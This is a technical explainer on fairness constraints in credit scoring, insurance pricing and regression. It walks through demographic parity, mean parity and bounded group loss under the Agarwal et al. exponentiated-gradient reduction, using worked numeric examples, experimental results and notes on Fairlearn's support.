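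Kozodoi and colleagues recommend equalized odds for lending. If one group defaults more often, equal approval rates will leave more of its members with debts they can't repay, and a default can hurt a borrower more than a refusal. Moldovan (2022), in *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring*, also warns that strictly equal approval rates could make lending unworkable. Moldovan assessed 12 methods on two credit data sets, one from the Romanian consumer loan market, and treated differences of up to 10 points in the error-rate measures as fair.

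### Fair in training, unfair afterwards

A classifier can satisfy its fairness constraint on the training data but violate it on new data. *FIFA*, the 2022 paper on imbalanced data, reports this problem for equalized odds. The problem is worst when some combinations of group and outcome are rare and the model is flexible enough to memorise its training examples.

The loop does not protect against unfairness on new applicants if the model memorises every training label. Such a model approves every repayer and no defaulters in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds on the training data. No inequality is ever violated, the multipliers on opposite inequalities cancel, and the loop returns the model that ordinary training would have produced, however many rounds it runs. On new applicants, that model might wrongly refuse 10% of repayers in group a and 25% in group b, because it had fewer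 examples from group b to learn from.

*FIFA* changes the training loss to require a wider margin on examples from rare combinations of group and label, which makes the model's decisions on similar new cases more reliable. In the paper's experiments, adding this loss to the reduction made fairness carry over to new data significantly better.

A simpler precaution is to measure disparities on data not used in training. Cruz and Hardt found that models trained under fairness constraints varied widely in how closely they met those constraints. Post-processing, with thresholds fitted on separate validation data, gave tighter control. Users of the reduction can also use validation data, by training models with several slacks and choosing among them. But this leaves fewer records for training, and a rare group may have too few to divide.

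### Choosing the top k people

Many organisations can serve only a fixed number of people. A clinic that can phone 50 patients a week will probably rank everyone by predicted risk and call the top 50. If the reduction enforced its fairness constraint at a different cut-off, the selection of those 50 patients is not guaranteed to satisfy it.

The ten-applicant example shows how poorly ranking applicants by the fair mixture's vote share can work. The vote share is 1 for the five repayers, 4/9 for group b's three defaulters and 0 for group a's two defaulters. Suppose the lender ranks applicants by vote share and breaks ties at random.

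| Loans available | Approved in a | Approved in b | b's distance from overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 25 points |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 10 points |
| 7 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 5 points |
| 8 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 20 points |

Only a lender with seven loans stays within the 5-point slack. With five loans, ranking reproduces the original unconstrained classifier exactly, so the fairness training has no effect.

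If the lender knows the number of loans in advance, it can include that limit in training. "Approve at most half of all applicants" is an inequality on an average over everyone, so it fits the form the reduction accepts. With this limit added, the best mixture for five loans approves 53% of group a and 45% of group b on average, with an error of 16%. The lender must then use the mixture's random decisions instead of ranking people by vote share. If the lender draws separately for each applicant, the number of approvals will vary around five, so it may need a reserve or a waiting list.

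A lender whose budget changes every month would have to retrain each time. To avoid that, it needs a score for which the groups' selection rates match at every cut-off, which means the distribution of scores must be the same in each group.

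## Demographic parity for continuous predictions

For a continuous prediction f(X), such as a credit score between 0 and 1, demographic parity requires

P[f(X) ≥ z | A = a] = P[f(X) ≥ z] for every group a and every threshold z.

*Fair Regression* (Agarwal et al., 2019) trains models that approximately satisfy demographic parity, using the same exponentiated-gradient loop as for yes/no decisions.

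The loop cannot handle the condition as it stands, because it needs a multiplier for each inequality and there are uncountably many. Four inequalities were enough for a classifier with two groups because it has one selection rate per group, but a score has a selection rate at every threshold z between 0 and 1. On a training set of n people, a model makes at most n different predictions, so only finitely many thresholds matter for that model. But those thresholds change whenever the base learner returns a new model, and the loop needs a fixed list.

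### Measuring the gap

Agarwal and colleagues again give each group a slack ε_a and require

|P[f(X) ≥ z | A = a] − P[f(X) ≥ z]| ≤ ε_a for every group a and every threshold z.

The largest value of the left-hand side over all thresholds is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance* between the group's predictions and everyone's. Suppose the model predicts 0.1 for half of group a, 0.9 for the other half, and 0.5 for everyone in group b. Both groups average 0.5, but a threshold of 0.7 selects half of group a and nobody in group b, so the distance between the two groups' predictions is 0.5.

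Some papers, including *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021), compare the groups with each other instead of with the whole population. The same slack then gives a stricter constraint, because a group is further from the other group than from the population.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance doesn't measure how far apart the predictions are. If everyone in group a scores 0.50 and everyone in group b scores 0.51, the distance is 1, the highest possible value. That is reasonable for a lender who might set the cut-off at 0.505, but less so for an insurer charging the two groups premiums of 500 and 510. A small distance limits the difference in averages, which can't exceed the distance times the range of the predictions. For premiums between 0 and 2,000, a distance of 0.05 keeps the groups' average premiums within 100 of each other.

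### What exact parity costs

If average outcomes differ between the groups, no model can satisfy parity and predict both groups perfectly. Zhao proves a lower limit on the error. With MAE for the mean absolute error within a group, any model that satisfies parity exactly has

MAE_a + MAE_b ≥ |E[Y | A = a] − E[Y | A = b]|.

Parity gives both groups the same average prediction, m. Each group's mean absolute error is at least the distance from m to its average outcome. The two errors therefore add up to at least the gap between the groups' average outcomes. This argument uses only the equality of the average predictions. Zhao's full theorem replaces the gap with the Wasserstein distance between the groups' outcomes, which measures how far outcomes would have to move for the two distributions to match. This distance can be positive even when the average outcomes are equal, for example when one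 group's outcomes are more spread out.

Suppose the average outcome is 0.6 in group a and 0.4 in group b. The two groups' errors must then add up to at least 0.2, but the limit does not determine how that total is split between them. If every outcome in a group equals its average and group a makes up 90% of the population, a model can predict 0.6 for everyone. Its error is then zero in group a and 0.2 in group b, but only 0.02 overall. Zhao warns that minorities can lose accuracy even when the overall figure hardly changes, so users should check the error within each group as well as the total.

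Demographic parity can be imposed on real data with only a small loss of overall accuracy. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) adjusts an existing model's predictions for two groups, White and non-White. On new data, aiming for exact parity removed more than 90% of the gap between the groups' predictions. R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains, fell by 0.0078 from 0.5817. Allowing about half of the original gap to remain reduced this loss by about 61%.

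### From one prediction to many yes/no questions

The 2019 algorithm turns regression into classification in three steps.

The first step rescales outcomes and predictions to lie between 0 and 1. The loss ℓ(y, u), the penalty for predicting u when the outcome is y, must also lie between 0 and 1 and be *Lipschitz-continuous*, which here means that changing the prediction or the outcome by some amount changes the loss by no more than that amount. Half the squared error, (y − u)²/2, meets both conditions on this scale, and so does a rescaled logistic loss.

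The second step picks N equally spaced thresholds, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1, and rounds every prediction down to a multiple of 1/N. The algorithm computes the loss as if each rounded prediction lay in the middle of its interval, and it also rounds the outcomes slightly. Together these approximations change the loss by at most 1/N, which is 0.025 for N = 40. This kind of discretisation also appears in post-processing, for example in *Fair regression via plug-in estimator and recalibration with statistical guarantees* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020).

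Rounding makes the list of constraints finite. If the groups' rounded predictions match at all N thresholds, they match at every other cut-off too, because no rounded prediction falls between two thresholds. But the groups' unrounded predictions can still differ. Suppose N = 4, and a model predicts 0.30 for everyone in group a and 0.45 for everyone in group b. Both round down to 0.25, so the algorithm finds no violation. A lender who uses the unrounded scores with a cut-off of 0.4 would approve all of group b and none of group a.

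The third step replaces each prediction with N yes/no questions: is it at least 1/N, is it at least 2/N, and so on. Training a separate classifier for each question could produce contradictions, such as a person who scores at least 0.75 but not at least 0.5. The algorithm therefore trains a single model f and treats the threshold as an extra input:

h(x, z) = 1 if f(x) ≥ z, and 0 otherwise.

Each "yes" moves the rounded prediction up by one step and changes the loss. The cost of a "yes" at threshold z is that change, multiplied by N because the algorithm averages over N thresholds:

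c(y, z) = N · [ℓ(y, z + 1/(2N)) − ℓ(y, z − 1/(2N))].

For half the squared error, this becomes

c(y, z) = (N/2) · [(y − z − 1/(2N))² − (y − z + 1/(2N))²] = (N/2) · [−2(y − z)/N] = z − y.

The cost of a "yes" is therefore proportional to the distance between the threshold and the true outcome, and is negative when the threshold is below the outcome and positive when it is above.

### A worked example with four thresholds

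Suppose N = 4 and an applicant's outcome is 0.6. Ignoring the rounding of the outcome, the costs are as follows.

| Threshold z | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a "yes" (z − 0.6) | −0.35 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Total cost up to this threshold | −0.35 | −0.45 | −0.30 | 0.10 |

The total is lowest at 0.5, so the preferred prediction lies between 0.5 and 0.75, the interval that contains 0.6. (The paper treats any prediction above 1 as 1, which would lower the last cost to about 0.17. The preferred prediction stays the same.)

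Now suppose that too few people in group b have predictions of at least 0.75, and too many in group a. The loop responds with a net multiplier at that threshold for each group. The fairness charge has the same form as for yes/no decisions, with an additional factor of N:

δ_{a,z} = N · (λ_{a,z}/p_a − (λ_{a,z} + λ_{b,z})).

The factor is there because the prediction costs are averages over all N thresholds, while each multiplier applies at only one. With 60% of people in group a, 40% in group b, and net multipliers of 0.03 and −0.03 at z = 0.75, the charge is 4 × 0.03/0.6 = 0.2 for group a and 4 × (−0.03)/0.4 = −0.3 for group b. If the applicant with an outcome of 0.6 belongs to group b, the costs become:

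| Threshold z | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a "yes" | −0.35 | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0.40 |
| Total cost up to this threshold | −0.35 | −0.45 | −0.60 | −0.20 |

The preferred prediction has moved up a step, to 0.75. For an applicant from group a with the same outcome, it stays at 0.5. For a group a applicant with an outcome of 0.8, it moves down from 0.75 to 0.5, because the penalty raises the cost of predicting 0.75 from −0.05 to 0.15. Applicants from either group whose outcomes are far from the threshold keep their preferred predictions. For example, the prediction for an outcome of 0.3 stays at 0.25.

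### Running the loop

Each combination of group and threshold has two multipliers, so two groups and 40 thresholds require 160 multipliers, compared with four for yes/no decisions. The rounds run as before, except that the algorithm sorts the new predictions within each group to find the share above each threshold.

The extra multipliers add little to the theoretical limit on the number of rounds, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints. The limit is 16B² · log(2|A|N + 1)/ν², or about 3.3 million rounds with B = 10 and ν = 0.05, roughly three times the limit for yes/no decisions. The fairness guarantee on the training data is weaker because the cost of a "yes" can now range from −1 to 1. At the same settings, the guarantee allows a violation of (2 + 2ν)/B, or 21 percentage points, on top of the slack, compared with 11 points for yes/no decisions.

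A larger N gives finer predictions but more constraints. In the theory, N grows like √n so that rounding adds no more error than sampling does.

Outliers can make an equally spaced grid useless. Suppose an insurer's largest claim is 100,000, but its premiums all lie between 200 and 900. With 40 thresholds, each step is 2,500, so every premium rounds down to zero and every group has the same distribution of rounded premiums. The insurer could cap the largest claims before rescaling. Agarwal and colleagues mention that the method extends to other ways of dividing the range, which would allow smaller steps where most premiums lie.

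A lender who uses only a few cut-offs does not need parity at every possible threshold. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) presents a post-processing method that fixes the share of each group scoring below a few chosen thresholds, for example by requiring 30% of every group to score below 0.4. The 2019 loop could give a similar result if it kept only the inequalities at those thresholds, but it would then not control the gap at the others.

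### Three ways to train the model

In each round the base learner has to find the model with the lowest total cost, given the current multipliers. Agarwal and colleagues offer three ways to do this.

| Base learner | Training rows for n people | Exact in principle? | Seconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-sensitive classifier | nN | Yes | 18.9 |
| Least squares on altered targets | n | No | 3.5–3.6 |
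| Original loss on altered targets | up to 2n | No | 3.6–3.7 |

The times are for 1,000 records from the law school data.

*Cost-sensitive classification* follows directly from the derivation. Each person appears once per threshold, with the threshold as an extra feature and the cost converted into a label and a weight. With 1,000 people and 40 thresholds, the dataset has 40,000 rows, and if the number of thresholds N grows like √n, 10,000 people would need about a million. The learner must also derive its predictions at every threshold from one function f, which standard classification software may not support. Gradient-based learners, such as logistic regression and neural networks, are usually easy to adapt.

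*Least squares* avoids the extra rows. For each person, the algorithm adds up the costs as in the tables above, finds the prediction with the lowest total and uses it as the target in place of the real outcome. It then fits an ordinary regression to these targets. The targets are quick to compute because everyone in the same group with the same rounded outcome has the same one.

This is a heuristic, because the regression uses only the point where each person's cost is lowest, not how the cost varies elsewhere. For example, if an applicant from group b has an outcome of 0.3 and the net multipliers at 0.75 have reached 0.1 and −0.1, the charge at that threshold is −1 and the target moves from 0.25 to 0.75.

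| Prediction | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 0 | −0.05 | 0.15 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| Squared distance from the target | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |

A regression fits everyone with one formula, so it may be unable to predict 0.75 for this applicant. Between 0.25 and 0.5, least squares gives 0.5, although 0.25 has the lower cost. Least squares also weights everyone's target equally, even if missing it would raise the cost far more for one person than for another.

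The third option trains with the *original loss* and works for any loss that is convex in the prediction. It uses the same targets, but includes two weighted copies of each person, whose combined loss is lowest at that person's target. For logistic regression, one copy has the label 0 and the other has the label 1. This may match the original problem better than least squares does, but it is also a heuristic because it uses only the point where the cost is lowest.

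The cost-sensitive learner in the experiments was not exact either. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a linear model by minimising a hinge loss, a smoother substitute for the weighted number of errors. None of their three implementations therefore meets their theorem's condition on the base learner.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

If the base learner is exact, the returned mixture Q̂ is close to the best fair mixture Q* for the population. With high probability,

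loss(Q̂) ≤ loss(Q*) + an error of order 1/√n,

and for every group a and every threshold z between 0 and 1, not just those on the grid,

|P[f(X) ≥ z | A = a] − P[f(X) ≥ z]| ≤ ε_a + an error of order 1/√n_a,

where n_a is the number of training examples in group a, f is a rounded model drawn from Q̂, and both errors leave out logarithmic factors. Small groups again get weaker protection.

The theorem requires that the loss be bounded and Lipschitz-continuous, that outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and 1, and that there be finitely many groups. Its conditions on the model family, the training slack, B and ν are much the same as those for classification.

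The range is easy to set in advance for grades or probabilities, but harder for costs with no natural maximum. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan also discretise the range in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024), and they consider having to know a bound in advance the main theoretical limitation of their method.

### Draw a model, do not average

The algorithm returns a randomised predictor, so the lender must draw one model for each applicant. If predictions are continuous, the lender can instead average them across the models. This gives each applicant a stable score, and its squared error is never higher than the expected squared error of a random draw. But averaging can break parity, as in this mixture of two equally weighted models.

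| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of group a | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second half of group a | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| First half of group b | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Second half of group b | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Both models satisfy parity exactly, since each gives half of every group a score of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Choosing between the models at random also satisfies parity. But if their scores are averaged, a cut-off of 0.7 selects half of group a and nobody in group b. Averaging only keeps the groups' mean predictions equal. A lender who wants stable scores can instead draw a model once for each person and keep using it, as with yes/no decisions.

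### The 2019 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested the algorithm on three data sets.

| Data set | Records | Prediction | Loss | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Probability of earning over $50,000 | Logistic | Sex |
| Law school | 20,649 | Student's grade average | Squared | Race (white or non-white) |
| Communities and crime | 1,994 | Violent crimes per 100,000 people | Squared | Whether most residents are white |

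The experiments also used random subsamples of 2,000 records from Adult and law school, which made five data sets in all. Each was split into equal halves for training and testing. For each data set, the algorithm ran with a grid of 40 thresholds and a range of slacks, and the solutions that no other solution beat on both training loss and disparity were evaluated on the test half. The models were linear or ensembles of trees. The trees badly overfitted the small data sets, so the reported results include them only for the full Adult and law school data. The cost-sensitive learner ran only on the three small data sets because it needs too many rows on the larger ones.

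The baseline for the two squared-loss tasks was a linear model by Johnson, Foster and Stine that minimises squared error while keeping its predictions uncorrelated with the protected attribute. With two groups, this is equivalent to mean parity. The 2019 algorithm gave better combinations of loss and disparity than this baseline.

The algorithm greatly reduced disparity on all the data sets, with little increase in loss except on communities and crime, where loss rose noticeably more. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that such a result is a reason to examine the quality of the data for each group. Zhao's lower limit is another possible explanation. If recorded crime rates differ greatly between the two kinds of community, any model that satisfies parity must make large errors on at least one of them, however good the data.

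For the logistic task on Adult, Agarwal and colleagues compared the 2019 algorithm with the 2018 classification reduction, using logistic regression or boosted trees as the reduction's base learner. The reduction's models also produce scores, but it enforces parity only at the 50% probability threshold. It still did slightly better than the 2019 algorithm when disparity was measured across all thresholds, and the difference was statistically significant on the full Adult data but not on the subsample.

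The algorithm that enforces parity at 40 thresholds performed worse than the one that enforces it at a single threshold, though it should not have. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to their least-squares and logistic heuristics, the only base learners they ran on the full Adult data. On the smaller data sets, these heuristics mostly matched the cost-sensitive learner. The logistic heuristic did better than least squares on both versions of Adult, so matching the base learner to the original loss seems to help. Someone with a similar task could reasonably try the older, single-threshold reduction first and measure its gaps at other cut-offs.

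Small test sets make such measurements unreliable. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap over many thresholds, so chance differences push it up. Suppose a test set has 600 people from one group and 400 from the other, about as many in total as the test half of the communities and crime dataset. By the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov formula, a perfectly fair model with finely graded predictions would typically have a distance of about 5 percentage points, and would exceed 9 points about one time in 20. Differences of a few points between methods on such data therefore mean little.

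### Later tests and criticism

Five years later, Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan said the 2019 algorithm appeared to be the "gold standard" among general methods that enforce parity during training. They also criticised it as computationally inefficient in theory and dependent on perfect solutions from its base learner. Using the 2019 authors' code, they compared it with their own post-processing method, which does not need the protected attribute at prediction time. The communities data had 1,984 usable records, and the law school and Adult samples had 2,000 each. The Adult task was to predict age.

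The post-processing method used 40% of the records to train its initial models, and another 40%, without their outcomes, to adjust the predictions. To make the comparison fair, Chzhen and colleagues trained the 2019 algorithm both on the first 40% alone and on the full 80% with outcomes. The table gives the average training time in seconds for one setting of the slack.

| Data set | 2019 algorithm, 80% of records | 2019 algorithm, 40% of records | Post-processing |
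|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and crime | 378 | 199 | 5.9 |
| Law school | 241 | 136 | 0.8 |
| Adult | 175 | 97 | 3.7 |

On the Communities and Crime and Law School data sets, post-processing matched or beat the 2019 algorithm on error and disparity combined, even when the 2019 algorithm had twice as many records with outcomes. The samples were small and the initial models were linear, so these results do not settle how the two approaches compare on large data sets with more flexible learners. The difference in speed is harder to dismiss. A few minutes per setting is tolerable for 2,000 records, but the 2019 algorithm retrains its model in every round, and a user who wants a full trade-off curve has to repeat the whole process for each slack value.

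Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to the grid in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* because it can introduce approximation error and gives the user another setting to tune. Their alternative needs no grid but uses the protected attribute at prediction time. For outcomes with a natural range, the approximation error is the smaller of these two problems with the grid, since the theory limits it to 1/N and the user can increase N. But a larger N gives the cost-sensitive learner more training rows, and the heuristics that avoid those rows lack the formal guarantee.

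Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan found few open-source programs that enforce parity in regression without using the protected attribute at prediction time. Fairlearn's reductions did not support demographic parity for regression then, and they still do not. Anyone who wants to use the 2019 parity algorithm has to adapt research code or implement it themselves.

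## Equal averages and bounded group loss in regression

The 2019 parity algorithm needs a grid because demographic parity applies at every threshold, but two weaker requirements don't need one. Mean parity requires only that the average prediction be the same in every group, and *bounded group loss* requires that the average prediction error in each group stay below a chosen level ζ.

### Mean parity as a shift in the targets

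Write μ_a for the model's average prediction in group a and μ_all for its average over everyone. Mean parity requires μ_a = μ_all for every group. These are the equations from the yes/no case with average predictions in place of selection rates, so the loop can use the same multipliers and the same formula for the fairness charge:

δ_a = λ_a/p_a − (λ_a + λ_b).

In classification the charge applied to an approval. Here it applies to each unit of the prediction, so with squared error the cost of predicting f for a person with outcome Y is (Y − f)² + δ_A·f. Completing the square gives

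(Y − f)² + δ_A·f = (f − (Y − δ_A/2))² + δ_A·Y − δ_A²/4.

The last two terms do not depend on the model, so fitting ordinary least squares to the shifted target Y − δ_A/2 minimizes the full sum. The charge shifts every target in a group by the same amount, down if it is positive and up if it is negative.

The least-squares shortcut for full parity also alters the targets, but it only approximates the true cost. For mean parity, the least-squares cost differs from the true cost by a constant, so the regression is an exact best reply if the learner finds the least-squares solution. Linear regression finds this solution, so the theorem's condition on the base learner holds here in practice.

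Suppose 60% of an insurer's customers belong to group a and cost it 400 a year on average, while the other 40% belong to group b and cost 300. The overall average is 360. If the model may use the group, exact mean parity requires lowering predictions for group a by 40 and raising those for group b by 60, so δ_a = 80 and δ_b = −120. The overall average stays at 360 because 0.6 × 40 = 0.4 × 60.

The shifts raise the mean squared error by 0.6 × 40² + 0.4 × 60² = 2,400. This increase is small compared with the unpredictable variation in claims. If the best model has a root-mean-square error of 1,000, its mean squared error rises from 1,000,000 to 1,002,400.

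The cap B on the multipliers has to suit the units in which costs are measured. A multiplier of 80 on the inequality μ_all − μ_b ≤ 0 produces these charges, so B must be at least 80. If the insurer first divides all costs by 1,000, squared errors shrink by a factor of a million but gaps by only a factor of a thousand, so a multiplier of 0.08 is enough.

Shifted targets can be negative, since a customer in group a with no claims now has a target of −40. Some regressions do not accept that. Poisson regression, which minimises f − Y·log f, needs a different conversion. Adding δf to its loss gives

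(1 + δ) · [f − (Y/(1 + δ)) · log f],

so the learner gives each example a weight of 1 + δ and divides its target by the same number, provided that δ is above −1. In the example, charges of 1/9 and −1/6 multiply group a's targets by 0.9 and group b's by 1.2, and both groups average 360.

### When the model cannot use the group

An insurer that may not use group membership in its prices has only proxies to work with. The best prediction of the shifted target is then

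E[Y | X] − ½·E[δ_A | X].

Each customer's shift is an average of the two groups' shifts, weighted by the customer's probability of belonging to each group, as with the charges in classification. Averaging weakens the correction, so the group shifts may have to be larger to compensate.

Whether they do depends on why the groups' costs differ. Suppose half the customers live in district 1, where 80% belong to group a, and half in district 2, where 40% do. The district is the only feature. The groups' costs still average 400 and 300, and the table compares two explanations for the difference.

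| | Cost depends only on group | Cost depends only on district |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, district 1 / district 2 | 380 / 340 | 480 / 240 |
| Gap between the groups' average predictions before correction | 16.7 | 100 |
| Target shifts needed, group a / group b | −40 / +60 | −240 / +360 |
| Resulting change, district 1 / district 2 | −20 / +20 | −120 / +120 |

If costs depend only on the group, the uncorrected gap comes from using the district to guess the group. Imperfect guessing shrinks the gap and the correction in the same proportion, so the original shifts still work. If costs depend on the district itself, the gap is the full 100, but only a sixth of the correction reaches the predictions, so the shifts must be six times as large.

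The figure of one sixth comes from how well the district identifies the group. The probability of belonging to group a, given the district, averages 67% for members of group a and 50% for members of group b. The two shifts must differ by the uncorrected gap divided by this 17-point difference. When the proxy is weak, the divisor is close to zero, so a small error in estimating it changes the shifts a lot.

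When costs depend on the district, withholding the group from the model also means that everyone pays 360, and the mean squared error rises by 14,400, compared with 2,400 if the model may use the group. Using the group could keep the districts' prices apart, but people in district 1 would pay either 440 or 540 depending on their group, which an insurer could hardly defend to those paying 540, since everyone in the district has the same expected cost of 480.

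Linear regression with two groups does not need the loop, because a linear fit to Y − δ_A/2 equals the fit to Y minus half the fit to δ_A. The insurer can run one regression for cost and another for group membership, then work out how much of the second fit to subtract. The loop is more useful with many groups, or with learners such as boosted trees, whose predictions are not linear in the targets.

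### Penalising the gap directly

Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, add a penalty to the squared error instead of playing a game. Their penalty, DPVar, is the variance of the average prediction across values of the protected attribute. For separate groups it equals

Σ p_a · (μ_a − μ_all)²,

which is 2,400 for the insurer's uncorrected model. They minimise the mean squared error plus α times DPVar, where α sets the strength of the penalty.

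The gradient they derive equals that of a regression with shifted targets, where the charge satisfies δ_A/2 = α·(μ_A − μ_all). The size of the shift therefore depends on the remaining gap, and a finite α never closes that gap completely. If the model is allowed to use group membership, a gap of 100 falls to 100/(1 + α), so α = 9 leaves a gap of 10. The exponentiated-gradient loop adds up violations across rounds, so its shifts can persist after the gap has fallen to the allowed slack.

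The penalty's main advantage is that A can be continuous and have many components, such as the ages and ethnic composition of a town's residents. The loop would need a multiplier for every combination of values. Petrulionyte and colleagues instead train a second model to predict the first model's output from A. Its output estimates the first model's average prediction at each value of A. The second model must be updated as the first one changes. One version, FBO, puts the current estimates into the gradient formula. The other, ITD, also accounts for how a change in the first model would affect several training steps of the second.

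A simulation with a known answer tested whether the penalty removes only the dependence on A that violates mean parity. A affected the average of one feature but only the spread of another. FBO came close to the best possible trade-off by keeping the second feature for prediction. A method that requires full independence might suppress both features.

Results were less clear on the benchmark of 21 data sets. ITD most often had the lowest error among the methods that met a given limit on DPVar, but results varied between repetitions. The "sensitive" attributes were numeric columns chosen because they predicted the outcome and could be inferred from other columns, so the benchmark tests the optimisation and not any real disparity. On the communities and crime data, with ten demographic percentages as A, an older dependence penalty called HSIC did about as well as FBO and ITD over most of the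 range. HSIC had missed the nonlinear relationship entirely in the simulation, so nonlinearity may matter little on the crime data. None of the comparisons included an exponentiated-gradient reduction.

### Bounded group loss

Equal averages do not ensure that a model predicts well for everyone. Bounded group loss addresses accuracy instead, by requiring

E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | A = a] ≤ ζ_a for every group a.

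Agarwal and colleagues minimise the overall loss subject to these limits. They give speech and face recognition as settings where the aim is good service for every group. Requiring equal errors can force a model to predict worse for a group that is easy to predict, to match one that is hard. Bounded group loss never requires this, because it sets no lower limit on error.

Each group needs one multiplier. A person in group a counts once in the overall loss, with weight 1/n, and once in the group's loss, with weight λ_a/n_a, where n_a is the size of the group. Relative to ordinary training, that person's weight is

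w_a = 1 + λ_a/p_a.

The model player's best response is therefore a single weighted regression with the original loss. Every weight is at least 1, so the regression keeps the original targets and doesn't flip any labels.

Suppose half of group a's customers cost the insurer 300 and half cost 500, while half of group b's cost 200 and half cost 400. Group b makes up 40% of customers. The insurer has no useful features, so its model predicts the same number for everyone. Ordinary regression predicts 360, with a mean squared error of 11,600 in group a and 13,600 in group b. A multiplier of 0.2 on group b raises its members' weight from 1 to 1 + 0.2/0.4 = 1.5. The prediction falls to 350, and the error becomes 12,500 in both groups. The overall error rises from 12,400 to 12,500.

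No single prediction can do better for both groups. A prediction below 350 gives group a an error above 12,500, and a prediction above 350 does the same for group b, so a limit of 12,000 is impossible to meet. Parity constraints can always be met, because a model that predicts the same number for everyone satisfies them.

### The algorithm and its test for impossible limits

The algorithm for bounded group loss uses the same exponentiated-gradient loop, but it keeps one score for each group and the base learner solves the weighted regression. In each round, a group's score changes by η times the difference between the new model's loss in that group and the limit. The stopping test requires a second regression.

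An approximate equilibrium exists even if the limits are impossible, because B keeps the multipliers finite. Passing the stopping test therefore does not show that the mixture meets the limits. The algorithm makes a separate check, and returns the mixture only if every group's loss is at most

ζ_a + (1 + 2ν)/B.

Otherwise the algorithm returns "null". Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a null result means no mixture of the available models meets the limits in the population. If the algorithm returns a mixture, the guarantees on its overall loss and on each group's limit have the same form as for demographic parity.

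The theory limits the number of rounds to 4B² · log(|A| + 1)/ν². With two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.05, that is about 176,000, compared with 3.3 million for parity on a 40-step grid. But the check is far too lenient at these settings. Loss in the theory ranges from 0 to 1, and the tolerance (1 + 2ν)/B is 0.11. If the insurer divides its costs by 1,000 and uses half the squared error, a squared error of 12,500 becomes 0.00625 and a limit of 12,000 becomes 0.006. The algorithm would then accept group losses up to 0.116 without reporting a problem.

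To be sure of detecting that this limit is impossible, the insurer would need B above 4,400, which raises the theoretical bound to about 34 billion rounds. Comparing each group's measured loss with its limit is much easier. If a mixture misses a limit, that does not prove the limit is impossible, because the algorithm may just need more rounds or a larger B.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest treating an unattainable limit as a sign that the insurer may need more data on the group or more informative features. In the example, data on more customers of the same kind would not help, because a single number cannot fit both groups. A feature that separated the groups would let the model predict 400 for one and 300 for the other, which would reduce both errors to 10,000, below the limit of 12,000.

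Outcomes are harder to predict for some groups than for others, so a single limit on loss has to be loose enough for the hardest group. The 2019 method allows a different limit for each group, but someone has to justify the differences. Its experiments tested only demographic parity, though later work tried bounded group loss on motor-insurance prices.

### Equal errors with unequal averages

The same customers illustrate that accuracy and parity are largely unrelated. Each group has two equally common kinds of customer, with costs of 300 and 500 in group a and 200 and 400 in group b.

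| Predictions for group a | Predictions for group b | Average, a / b | Mean squared error, a / b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 | 300, 300 | 400 / 300 | 10,000 / 10,000 |
| 360, 360 | 360, 360 | 360 / 360 | 11,600 / 13,600 |
| 260, 460 | 360, 360 | 360 / 360 | 1,600 / 13,600 |

Predicting each group's own average gives the groups identical errors and average predictions that differ by 100. Of the three models, only this one meets a limit of 10,000 on each group's error. Predicting 360 for everyone satisfies demographic parity but leaves group b with the larger error.

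The model in the last row satisfies mean parity even though its error is more than eight times as large in group b as in group a. Its predictions are also distributed differently in the two groups, since only group a has any above 400. An insurer that reports equal average premiums therefore hasn't shown that its prices are equally accurate for both groups or that both groups face the same range of prices.

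### What Fairlearn supports

Bounded group loss is the only regression constraint that Fairlearn's reductions support, so they cannot enforce mean parity or demographic parity in regression. Readers could easily conclude otherwise from the table in Fairlearn's *Mitigations*, which lists six fairness definitions for ExponentiatedGradient and GridSearch without separating classification from regression. MeanLoss is the average loss, the default quantity to minimise in regression, though its name may suggest a constraint on average predictions.

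Fairlearn 0.14.0, from June 2026, did not change this. The *v0.14.0* change list covers software compatibility, documentation and a fix to an unrelated method. The *Installation and version guide* shows that version 0.15.0 was already in development.

The library has another method for demographic parity with continuous outputs. AdversarialFairnessRegressor trains a neural network while a second network is trained to predict the protected attribute from the first network's output. It is not a reduction and does not accept an arbitrary base learner.

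To use bounded group loss, the user passes a loss and a limit, upper_bound, to the BoundedGroupLoss class. SquareLoss and AbsoluteLoss are available for continuous outcomes. SquareLoss is the full squared error, so a limit chosen for the halved version in the 2019 paper has to be doubled. Both losses also need a minimum and maximum value, and Fairlearn clips anything outside that range before it calculates the loss. With a range of 0 to 1,000, a claim of 20,000 counts as 1,000, so a prediction of 900 appears to miss by 100. Clipping could therefore hide large errors for a group with more very large claims.

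Rescaling outcomes to between 0 and 1 also prevents a single round from shifting B too sharply toward one group. In the insurer's original units, group b's error of 13,600 exceeds a limit of 12,500 by 1,100. At Fairlearn's initial learning rate of 0.02, that excess adds 22 to the group's score in one round, which is enough to give it nearly all of B. The automatic setting for the tolerance ν is also unreliable here, because Fairlearn bases it on the uncertainty in measuring classification error.

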